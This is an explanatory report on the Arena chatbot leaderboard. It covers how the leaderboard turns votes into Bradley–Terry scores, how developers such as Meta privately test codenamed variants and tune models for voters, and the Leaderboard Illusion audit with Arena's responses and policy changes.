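# Crowdsourced Chatbot Leaderboards as a Shared Target for AI Developers

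## How Arena turns votes into a score that all developers share

Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The company that runs it, also called Arena, uses those votes to rank large language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers. The site was called Chatbot Arena until 2024 and LMArena until January 2026. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). It included models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

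Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that sets out the site's method, describes two faults in such lists. The questions can leak into models' training data, and many open-ended tasks have no single right answer. Arena instead lets the public ask the questions and vote on the answers. The resulting score measures what these voters like, and the same crowd's votes determine the score of every developer on the leaderboard.

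### One battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user enters any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user then votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Users who cannot decide may continue the conversation with both models and vote later, but most don't. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. A keyword filter also removes conversations that mention a model or its maker.

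Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare two responses rather than mark each out of ten, because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard. This makes voting easy, but the vote does not record the voter's reason, which may be a correct answer, a friendlier tone or a tidier layout.

Since May 2026, some of the votes have come from people who did not set out to compare models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that began in March and turns 10% of direct chats (in which a user talks to a single model) into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It now estimates and subtracts both effects, but this only corrects biases that someone has noticed and can put into a formula.

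### From votes to a score

The obvious way to rank the models would be by the share of battles each one wins. But a model that has met only weak opponents would then look strong, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, explain. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength number, written β. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

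P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

If A and B are equally strong, A's chance of winning is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's strength increases relative to B's. The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the β values that make the actual votes most probable. This method can rank two models even if voters never compared them directly. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the fit places A above C.

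Arena then converts the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, ranked the first models with the Elo system itself, which updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but most language models stay the same once released, so the order of the votes should not matter. The site switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023 for that reason. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which the research group then running the site announced the switch.

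On the chess scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With R for the Arena score, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A seven-point lead gives odds of 10^(7/400), or about 1.04 to 1, which is a win rate of about 51% in decided battles. A 100-point lead gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or a win rate of about 64%.

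Only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in the table, and three developers, Google, Meta and Anthropic, held all fifteen places. By the formula, the model in fifteenth place would still beat the leader in about 45 battles out of 100. A developer that finds a way to please voters slightly more often can therefore climb many places.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predicted result of any matchup. A rising score therefore shows that a model beats its rivals more often, but it cannot show that the model's answers are good in any absolute sense. Even a vote of "both are bad" can count as only a draw.

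### What the score takes for granted

A different sample of voters would have produced a slightly different score, so Arena computes a 95% confidence interval around each score. If the votes were gathered many times over, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. The fewer votes a model has, the wider its interval. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled and it has at least 1,000 votes. After 1,000 decided battles against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate is known to within about 3 percentage points either way, or a little over 20 points of Arena score. Using only head-to-head battles, it would take nearly 10,000 to distinguish a true 51% win rate from an even match.

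The leaderboard shows this uncertainty as a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. To find the best rank a model could hold, Arena counts the models whose entire interval lies above that model's interval and adds one. To find the worst, it counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of that model's interval and adds one. If two models' spreads overlap, the votes don't establish which model ranks higher. Advertisements that call a model "number one" usually omit the spread.

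The intervals account for chance in the voting. They are reliable only if the results in the table are a fair sample of the results that models obtained, and a sample can be unfair in two different ways.

Arena does not show every pair of models equally often. Without a correction, the pairs it shows most would have too much influence on the fitted scores. Arena therefore weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair came up, so a vote on a pair shown twice as often counts half as much. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, states that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the company sets the sampling.

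Reweighting votes cannot correct the bias that arises when a developer chooses which score to publish after the votes are in. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, waits for both scores and publishes the higher one. That score will tend to be too high, just as the higher of two die throws averages about 4.5 while a single throw averages 3.5. Singh and colleagues prove that whenever scores vary by chance, the highest of several has a higher expected value than any single one. The confidence interval does not reflect this bias, because it is calculated as if the published score were the only one. The method therefore needs both honest voters and someone to make sure that developers do not choose which of their results the public sees.

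The Bradley–Terry fit also assumes that each model stays the same. When LMSYS adopted it, the group began counting votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, and the older version scored 1,201 while the newer one scored 1,152. LMSYS was not sure why, but thought a change in the site's users might explain part of the gap. A score applies to only one version of a model, and a company can change a model that runs on its own servers without telling anyone.

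### From research project to company

Arena began in April 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as what it now calls "a PhD research experiment". It had collected about 130,000 votes by that December and more than 3 million by the spring of 2025. In April 2025 its founders, Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, turned the project into a company. The company, then called LMArena, told its users that staying neutral would always be essential to the business.

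The following month, investors put in $100 million in a seed round that valued the company at $600 million. A further $150 million in January 2026 raised the valuation to about $1.7 billion, and the company took its present name on 28 January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reported the newest round, $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in October. Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses and to the developers it ranks. This service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

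### How votes reach a developer

Voters' judgments reach a developer by three routes, and the public score is the most visible. Customers, investors and journalists see it when the developer does, so it is worth advertising and improving. Under the current policy, neither Arena nor the developer can stop the test of a released model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

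A company can privately test an unreleased version of a model by entering it in Arena under a codename. Ordinary users encounter it in battles without knowing whose it is. Once the rating has settled, Arena sends the result only to the developer and takes the private variant down. Arena's policy lets a developer test several variants before it makes any of them public. Arena presents this as a benefit to users, whose votes can influence "which models move forward". These votes help the company choose among models it has already built.

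The last route is through conversations and votes, which can shape a model while its developer is still building it. Arena states in *How It Works* that it shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers "to help them build better models". In the policy, it promises conversation data to developers that test unreleased models, after software has removed personal details. Arena also publishes some of its data for anyone to use. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives the prompts anyway, because the model needs them to answer.

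LMArena told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained, which ones get released". The remark is weak evidence of how large the effect is, because the company has an interest in persuading voters that their votes matter. But it does show that Arena sees influencing developers as part of its purpose.

### Training on preferences

Records of battles are useful to developers because of how chatbots are trained. Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions in a way people find useful. Developers then adjust the model to give answers that people rate higher, a step called preference training.

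People cannot read and rate the millions of answers this takes, so developers commonly train a second program to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. Its training data are choices that people made between two answers to the same prompt, and a standard method adjusts the program until those choices come out as probable as possible under a familiar formula:

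P(people prefer answer a to answer b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_b − r_a))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to single answers instead of whole chatbots. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs.

Each battle provides what either method needs: a prompt, two answers and a choice. A reward model trained on enough battles in effect predicts Arena votes, and its developer can use it as often as it likes without waiting for a voter. Developers also collect reactions from their own customers and pay people to compare answers, so Arena's data may be only a minor part of what any developer trains on.

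### One target for every competitor

Singh and colleagues begin their audit with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The usual worry is that scores rise while the models get no better. A shared target could also draw competing companies towards the same kind of answer, even if the score still accurately reflects what voters like.

In an invented example, 60% of voters prefer long, detailed answers, 40% prefer short ones, and two models differ only in which kind they give. The detailed model wins 60% of the battles, which Arena's formula converts into a lead of about 70 points, twice the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The developer of the brief model can erase that lead by making its answers longer. If every developer does the same, none keeps an advantage, and the voters who prefer short answers no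 longer find a model that suits them.

The pull toward similar chatbots may not be that strong. Arena's score averages over every kind of prompt, so one model can earn 1,500 points by writing good code and another by writing good fiction. Developers may also care more about other tests, or about paying customers whose tastes differ from those of Arena's voters. And if rival chatbots do resemble each other, the leaderboard is only one possible cause. Their makers also train them on much the same public text, hire from the same small group of researchers and study each other's products closely.

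## What developers have said and done about their Arena rank

A leaderboard can make rival chatbots more alike only if their developers try to climb it. Companies rarely explain their training choices, so the evidence about their aims comes mostly from advertisements, interviews and the models they have entered on the site. Meta's case is the most revealing because its entry caused a public row.

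### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In its launch post, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two downloadable models, by citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score would have ranked second on the leaderboard that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog on 17 April, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,439 and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest at 1,407.

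Meta entered one version of Maverick in the Arena and released a different one for download. The Arena entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality", so Meta had disclosed that the versions differed. But the launch post also invited readers to download Maverick, and many would naturally have assumed that the score was for the version they were downloading.

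Users soon began asking Arena about the entry. Arena replied in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as Arena expected. In the statement, Arena objected to the labelling but did not criticise Meta for tuning a model to please voters. Arena published the results of more than 2,000 battles so that outsiders could examine them, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

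The downloadable version did much worse, ranking 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The same article reports that the gaps between scores were often tiny, and that an older Alibaba model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fall of thirty places can therefore exaggerate the difference in votes.

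The downloadable version still ranked low after more votes, at 260th of 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. Most of its decline is due to newer models ranking above it, so it is fairer to compare it with models from its own time. The experimental version had beaten GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025. The downloadable version now ranks below Gemini 2.0 Flash (217th) and both versions of GPT-4o dated 2024 (236th and 251st).

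Two versions of one model thus ended up far apart on the same leaderboard, which is good evidence that a developer can gain many places without building a more capable model. The gap is a poor measure of how much Meta's training changed the model's answers, because some of it could come from choosing a version that scored well by chance. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before the launch.

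About three weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that Meta's engineers had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would place "way at the top", according to Willison's transcript. He said the released model was "further down" because it had no such tuning. He also said that many benchmarks are easy to game and often test things ordinary users never do, and that Meta would be guided mainly by what people wanted from its own products.

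Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to say this, since it made a poor rank look like a choice. But the experimental version's score supports his claim that tuning for Arena is easy. His remarks also show that a company can optimize for Arena's voters and still doubt that those voters resemble its customers.

Meta has since returned to near the top of the leaderboard. In November 2026 its Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,512 points, and two other Muse models were in the top fifteen. The scores can't show whether Meta tuned these models for voters or simply built better ones.

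### Codenames and launches

Other large developers also test models on Arena before release. LMArena told its users in 2025 that it had been running evaluations with developers since March 2024, and described Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI as "incredibly active". OpenAI tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit". DeepSeek had prototypes on the site months before its R1 model made it famous in the West in early 2025.

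The best-known codename is "nano-banana", which LMArena confirmed was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a model that makes and edits pictures. Journalists were already guessing that Google had made it a week before its launch in August 2025. A mysterious codename can generate publicity, which gives a developer a reason to put a model on Arena even if it never looks at the votes.

LMArena told users that companies learn from their votes "which phrasing sounds more helpful" and "what tone feels more human", and that testing helps models "optimize for millions of real people's preferences". It also argued that nobody can prepare for the test, because around 70% of each month's prompts are new. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that models memorize the questions, but it does not answer Zuckerberg's point, because a developer that learns which tone voters like can use that tone on new questions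 too.

Arena also argues that AI companies have always tested many versions of a model privately, and that the site merely opens this process to the public. This is probably true, but a company that chooses between versions in private relies on its own staff, customers or preferred tests. When several companies choose on Arena, the same voters help pick the winner for all of them. The site could therefore make rival models more alike even if it never led anyone to run more tests.

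Some developers' successive attempts are still visible on the public leaderboard. Amazon has six entries called "amazon-nova-experimental-chat", with labels that appear to be dates from October 2025 to February 2026. On 22 November 2026, they ranked 235th, 232nd, 216th, 182nd, 157th and 125th, in date order. Baidu, a Chinese developer, entered two previews of its ERNIE 5.0 model before the January version. The October preview ranked 143rd, the December preview 89th and the January version 94th.

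Amazon kept submitting new versions of a chat model to the same voters, and it climbed steadily. Its engineers may have studied each month's votes before making the next version, or they may have ignored the votes while their models got better anyway. Either would explain the climb, and the entries don't show what the engineers did between versions.

Google and OpenAI provided a faster example in November 2024, which Willison followed on his blog. An experimental Gemini model dated 14 November took first place, then lost it to a version of ChatGPT-4o dated 20 November. Google regained it with another experimental Gemini dated 21 November. A week is too short to build a large model from scratch, although it may be long enough to adjust one. If Google was responding to OpenAI, it had probably already done most of the work on its second version and was choosing when to release it. Competition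 for first place can therefore affect which models companies release, and when, without much changing how they train them.

Companies do not always publicize a good Arena rank. OpenAI updated GPT-4o again in March 2025. In the announcement, as Willison quoted it, the company promised better handling of detailed instructions, improved coding and "fewer emojis", but did not mention Arena, where the new version had just reached second place. OpenAI was clearly adjusting the style of the model's answers as well as their accuracy. It may have been responding to Arena's voters, complaints from its own far more numerous users, or both.

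The most direct statement about how OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, use the results comes from LMArena, which sells the evaluations. In a press release announcing its January funding round, LMArena (2026) said that all three were using its evaluations to improve their models, including for "user preferences". LMArena had an interest in saying so, but it named the three publicly, and any of them could have objected if the claim were false. LMArena did not say whether the evaluations changed how these companies trained their models or only helped them choose between finished versions.

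Anthropic is missing from that list and from LMArena's earlier list of very active developers, although it has supplied models to the site. LMArena acknowledged in 2025 that developers differ in how much they value human preferences and that some engage with its users more than others. Arena's account does not support the idea that every major developer tries equally hard to win votes.

### The paid service

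Developers can now also pay LMArena to evaluate their models. Its September 2025 announcement of the service, *AI Evaluations*, promised a detailed evaluation based on users' feedback, samples of that feedback so that customers can check the results, and a guaranteed delivery date. According to LMArena, the evaluations cover fields such as software engineering, law and medicine. A developer might learn from the public score that its model loses slightly more often than a rival's, but a breakdown by field could show that the losses come mainly from legal questions, which is much more useful for deciding what to fix.

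The service's annualized revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million in June 2026. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a year, so these figures correspond to about $2.5 million and $8.3 million a month. Customers pay for the evaluations they use, and Constantin reported that Arena's chief executive has acknowledged that the income is not recurring.

These sales are better evidence of Arena's influence than its own statements are, because companies do not usually spend millions of dollars a month on information they do not plan to use. But the total covers both developers and businesses that want to know which chatbot to buy, and those businesses' orders need not affect how anyone trains a model.

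Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks, which could compromise its neutrality. TechCrunch's interview with two of Arena's founders, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, raised the question of how a benchmark can be neutral when the ranked companies "are also their backers". That description fits at least OpenAI and Google if "backers" means customers. It is misleading if it means shareholders, because the investors that LMArena named in January 2026 were venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm, and did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

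Arena's main answer is that selling a rank would be bad business. Its customers want an independent judge, so accepting even a nine-figure payment for first place would destroy the platform's value, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026). When Arena launched the service, it also promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It said it would keep the leaderboard free and reserve a sizable share of battles for public and open-source models.

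This is a strong argument against selling ranks outright. Such sales would be hard to keep secret, and customers who paid for an independent judge would leave if they found out. The argument is weaker against small concessions. Arena decides how many private variants a developer may test and how much data it receives, and the developers who care most about those rules are among its customers. A rule that slightly favoured them would not look like bribery, and Arena might sincerely believe it was good for users too.

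LMArena's paid evaluations could give customers an advantage even if it counts every vote fairly. Suppose two companies have equally good models, but only one buys a detailed evaluation. That company can learn where voters dislike its model's answers, fix those weaknesses and win more battles. LMArena promised flexible prices for open-weight models and nonprofit institutions, which should reduce this advantage. But lower prices would also lead more developers to study the same voters, which could make their models more alike.

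Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, sees this influence as a benefit. When the service reached $100 million, he thanked voters in *$100M in eight months* for "guiding AI towards your values" and compared taking part to voting in a democracy. The comparison is generous to Arena, because developers can disregard its results, while an elected government has to accept the result of a vote.

### Newer models that rank no higher

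Several companies have done just that. If a developer cared above all about its rank, it would hesitate to release a model that voters like no better than the previous one. Anthropic has released several. On 22 November 2026, Arena gave these scores to four of its models (the words in brackets are settings for how much work the model does before it answers):

| Model | Arena score | Price per million tokens | Median cost of a task |
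|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 | $20 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | $32 | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | $40 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 | $20 | $0.06 |

The newer Fable 5.2 costs more than three times as much per task as Opus 4.6, but Arena's formula gives it just under a 50% chance of beating Opus 4.6 when voters pick a winner. Anthropic presumably expects customers to pay the higher price because Fable 5.2 does something better, but that advantage does not win votes on the text leaderboard.

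This may reflect the questions more than Anthropic's priorities. Arena introduces its text leaderboard as a guide to the best model for "everyday chat". Any of these models will give a good answer to someone who wants a polite email or a recipe for leftover rice, and neither request requires the ability to solve much harder problems. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $3 per million tokens and scores 1,498, only four points behind Fable 5.2.

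Other votes on the same site suggest that a model's rank depends heavily on the task. In December 2024 Arena's researchers opened WebDev Arena, where users ask for a small web application and compare two results. Google's newest experimental Gemini had just taken first place on the general leaderboard. In the web development table that Willison posted, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 1,213 points and the same Gemini came second with 1,017. A gap of 196 points means that Claude would win about three out of four decided battles. A developer that judged its models only by general chat could easily have missed this lead.

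OpenAI's record is harder to explain as a single-minded pursuit of rank. On 22 November 2026, none of its models was in the top fifteen, including its newest, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranked 101st, above GPT-5.2 on its high setting (108th), GPT-5 on its high setting (113th) and GPT-5 Chat (126th). GPT-5 ranked below this chatbot, which had come out months earlier, even though OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on Arena before releasing it and LMArena counts OpenAI among its customers.

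Small differences in rank may be due to chance, so the order of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 means little. But a developer that released models only when they beat its older ones on Arena would not usually produce a list like this. The list is also weak evidence against the suspicion that paying customers can buy a high rank.

Arena could still have strongly influenced training. If every developer had already trained its models to suit Arena's voters, their scores would bunch together near the top, and a more capable successor would have little to gain from everyday questions. The scores would also bunch together if developers had ignored Arena and their models had become good enough for most of what its users ask.

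## An audit of Arena's records and Arena's reply

Arena publishes the scores of released models but not how many unreleased versions each developer tried first. The best public estimate comes from an audit that Singh and colleagues published in April 2025, a few weeks after the Llama 4 launch. The audit draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers.

Several of the auditors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and described how the study began. In late 2024 they submitted Aya Expanse, one of Cohere's open-weight models, and noticed that it appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models did. When they asked Arena about it that November, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. Cohere would gain from rules that gave its models more battles, so the auditors' choice of comparisons deserves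 scrutiny. Their raw counts are easier to trust because the paper lists every codename and invites developers to correct mistakes.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper later that year. The abstract of that version keeps the main counts and percentages but no longer names the companies. It also narrows one claim on the point Arena had objected to. The earlier abstract reported a gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data "on the arena distribution". The later one specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 hard prompts taken from Arena and graded by a language model instead of by voters.

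### Counting the codenamed models

Arena's public data omitted battles involving private variants, so no one could count the variants from it. LMSYS had promised in its 2024 policy to release such battles with the model labelled "anonymous".

The auditors therefore wrote a script that visited the site between January and March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. In each battle, it asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model gives away its identity, so the script should not have affected any model's score.

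Most models answered. One codenamed "kronus" identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times, and another, "enigma", named Google 220 times. On the main leaderboard, the auditors found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, 4 from Cohere, 1 from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images, for a total of 43.

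Some of these attributions rest on little evidence. Seven of Meta's 27 variants were called "unicorn-engine" and numbered 1 to 7, and each was identified by at most four of its own answers. A model's answer can also mislead. Two Nvidia variants gave their name as Llama Nemotron, because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama, and several of Arena's own experimental systems gave theirs as ChatGPT. Another company's adaptation of Llama could therefore have been counted in Meta's total. Without the seven doubtful variants, Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google. The totals could also be too low, since the answers of 14 private models never identified their makers.

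The script's timing matters more than these errors. The auditors acknowledge that it ran while Meta was preparing to launch Llama 4, so it recorded Meta at its busiest and may have recorded other developers between launches. They also suspect that the practice was older, because Google took first place twice in one week in November 2024, which they consider unlikely unless Google was testing several variants in parallel.

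LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the audit's claims, but not its count of Meta's variants. The disagreement is over who was allowed to test this way and who knew about it.

### Who could test privately

The auditors called private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena replied that the policy had been public since 1 March 2024. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "the policy".

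The May 2024 version of LMSYS's posted rules already allowed anonymous tests, which a developer could end early by withdrawing its model. The developer would receive the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. The rules did not mention testing several variants of one model at once, so a reader would have learned that private testing existed, but not that a company could enter 27 candidates and release whichever did best.

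LMArena came close to conceding this when it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. But it denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked while the site had capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

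That comparison is fair but incomplete. Including image models, the audit itself found six private variants from Cohere, three from OpenAI and one from xAI. However, Cohere had never tested privately before 2025, and the auditors submitted its four variants on the main leaderboard as part of their own experiments. Cohere's staff had learned about parallel testing by asking. Their experience suggests that Arena allowed parallel testing for developers who asked, but that a developer could compete for months without knowing the option existed.

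The auditors infer from the absence of academic laboratories that Arena had told only certain developers. A simpler explanation may be that a university group that trains one model and publishes it has no variants to choose between. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, it would favour companies that can afford to build many candidates. Testing many candidates would also take a lot of volunteers' time, since 27 variants would need at least 27,000 votes under Arena's current minimum.

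### Which models voters saw

The auditors also measured how often each model appeared. They define a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles that include it, and they compare developers by the highest rate that any of their models reached on any day. This table gives those peaks for nine developers:

| Developer | Model at its peak | Battles with the model, out of those collected that day | Rate |
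|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Amazon | raspberry-exp-beta-v1 (private) | 27 of 165 | 16.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
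| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

The samples are small, but chance could not explain the gap between 3% and 34%. Comparing peaks does exaggerate it, though, because a company with fifteen models on the site has many more opportunities for an unusually high day than a company with one. Picking the best of many scores favours the larger company for the same reason. Reka's rate may not have been low, since each model would appear in 3.3% of battles if Arena drew evenly from 60 models.

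LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of the five highest peaks belong to private variants, which had no public rank. Newness probably explains more, since Arena also gave new models extra battles so their ratings would settle quickly, and the GPT-4.5 preview peaked the day after its release. A developer that keeps entering new variants will therefore keep getting extra battles, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

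The two sides also judged the sampling by different standards. The 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing the pairs of chatbots for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. The auditors saw no evidence that Arena was doing this and urged it to start. But Arena was also running a public website, and visitors who saw only mediocre chatbots might not come back. Arena's reweighting can keep the scores unbiased under either approach, but it cannot equalize the number of prompts each developer receives.

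### Who received the data

Arena had collected 3 million votes by spring 2025, which correspond to about 6 million answers because each battle has two. The auditors estimated each developer's share of these answers. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. All 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%.

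A developer does not necessarily receive all the prompts in its share. If another firm hosts a model, the model's developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations and votes involving the model. Having more variants also brings a developer more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Past prompts are useful to developers because users repeat them. In Cohere's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Each prompt also goes to two models, so competing developers often receive the same question from the same person.

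LMArena objected that the audit put the share of open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ almost entirely because the two sides defined "open" differently. The auditors used "open-source" for models whose permissive licences allow nearly any use, and counted models such as Llama and Google's Gemma, whose licences are more restrictive, separately as "open-weight". LMArena combined the two groups. The audit's shares for them, 8.8% and 29.7%, add up to 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

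On either count, proprietary models received about 60% of the data. The 83 open-weight models received a little under a third, roughly in proportion to their number, since they made up about a third of the models in the audit. The data was split much less evenly among companies. OpenAI could pool everything its models received, while the open-weight share was divided among many developers. Meta was one of those developers, so it counts on both sides of the comparison.

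### Retired models

Arena has to retire some old models, but the auditors found that it had dropped far more than it had announced. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, while Arena's published code listed 47 as retired. The auditors call all 205 "silently deprecated", but some were probably on Arena's list already, since the two figures add up to more than 243.

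According to the audit, Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. That left 20% of proprietary models active, compared with about 12% of open-weight ones. The models' ages could explain some of this gap.

A retired model keeps its old results but gets no new ones, which can distort the ranking if people start asking different questions. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model is mediocre in English but excellent in Russian, and Arena retires it while most prompts are still in English, its score will stay too low, and the models that beat it will keep credit for wins they would not repeat on today's prompts. The auditors simulated this with four models and 2,000 battles that gradually moved from one kind of task to another. When they removed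 one model halfway through, all four were ranked in the wrong place. But they chose extreme win rates, with one model beating the retired one 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second. The simulation proves that retirement can reorder a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement reordered Arena's.

The damage would be worse if retirements split the models into groups with no votes between them, because the Bradley–Terry model could not then rank models across groups. This seems unlikely on Arena, where old votes still connect retired models to those that stayed longer.

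LMArena did not contest the figure of 205. It said it would explain more clearly how it retires models and would mark the ones it had retired.

### The choice of which score to publish

Arena first responded to the audit on Twitter. It said its policy stopped developers from "just reporting the highest score they received", because it published a score only for the model a developer released.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) objected that this skipped the most interesting part of the paper. Arena's rule prevents a developer from advertising one version's score while releasing another, but the developer can still test dozens of versions and release the highest-scoring one.

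Willison proposed a footnote beside any model in first place, stating how many variants its developer had tested and how the others had scored. This would help even readers who do not mind private testing. If all 20 of a company's variants scored well, the company has probably built a good family of models. If one scored far above the rest, its score may be due to luck, or the developer may have found a style that voters like.

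Willison wrote on 30 April 2025, before Arena published its longer reply, which does address the subject. In it, Arena argues that choosing the best score creates a small bias that fades as new votes arrive, and that helping developers find their best model is "a good thing". The second argument is reasonable, because users benefit when a company releases the better of two candidates. But neither is a reason to keep the other scores secret. Perhaps developers would test less if everyone could see their failures, and Arena's users would then lose their early look at new models, but Arena did not argue this.

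Secrecy also hides how hard each developer is trying to please Arena's voters, because a company that enters 27 candidates looks the same on the leaderboard as one that enters a single finished model.

### What Arena has changed

Arena first rewrote its rules. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, stated that all developers could test multiple variants. Arena also promised to list retired models publicly from 15 June 2025 and to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that outsiders could reproduce it. LMSYS had committed to sharing only 20%, explaining that withholding the rest reduced the risk of developers overfitting to the data.

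Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is less generous to outsiders. It says that Arena releases "a fraction" of its data and no longer mentions all the votes. It still promises conversation data to developers that test unreleased models, but omits the old limit of 20%. The audit's criticism was that a few companies learned far more from Arena's volunteers than everyone else did, and these changes, as written, could widen that gap.

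The audit made five recommendations, and the 2026 policy adopts only parts of them:

| What the auditors recommended | What the policy of 30 April 2026 provides |
|---|---|
| Ban the withdrawal of scores: publish the result of every variant tested, and how many there were | Only the developer receives the results of unreleased models, and it may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants for each developer | Multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", with no number |
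| Set clear, checkable criteria for retiring models | Examples of reasons for retirement, and a right to retire models |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Typically uniform sampling, with extra battles for new or leading models |
| Publish all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | A public list of retired models, but no list of private variants and no sampling rates |

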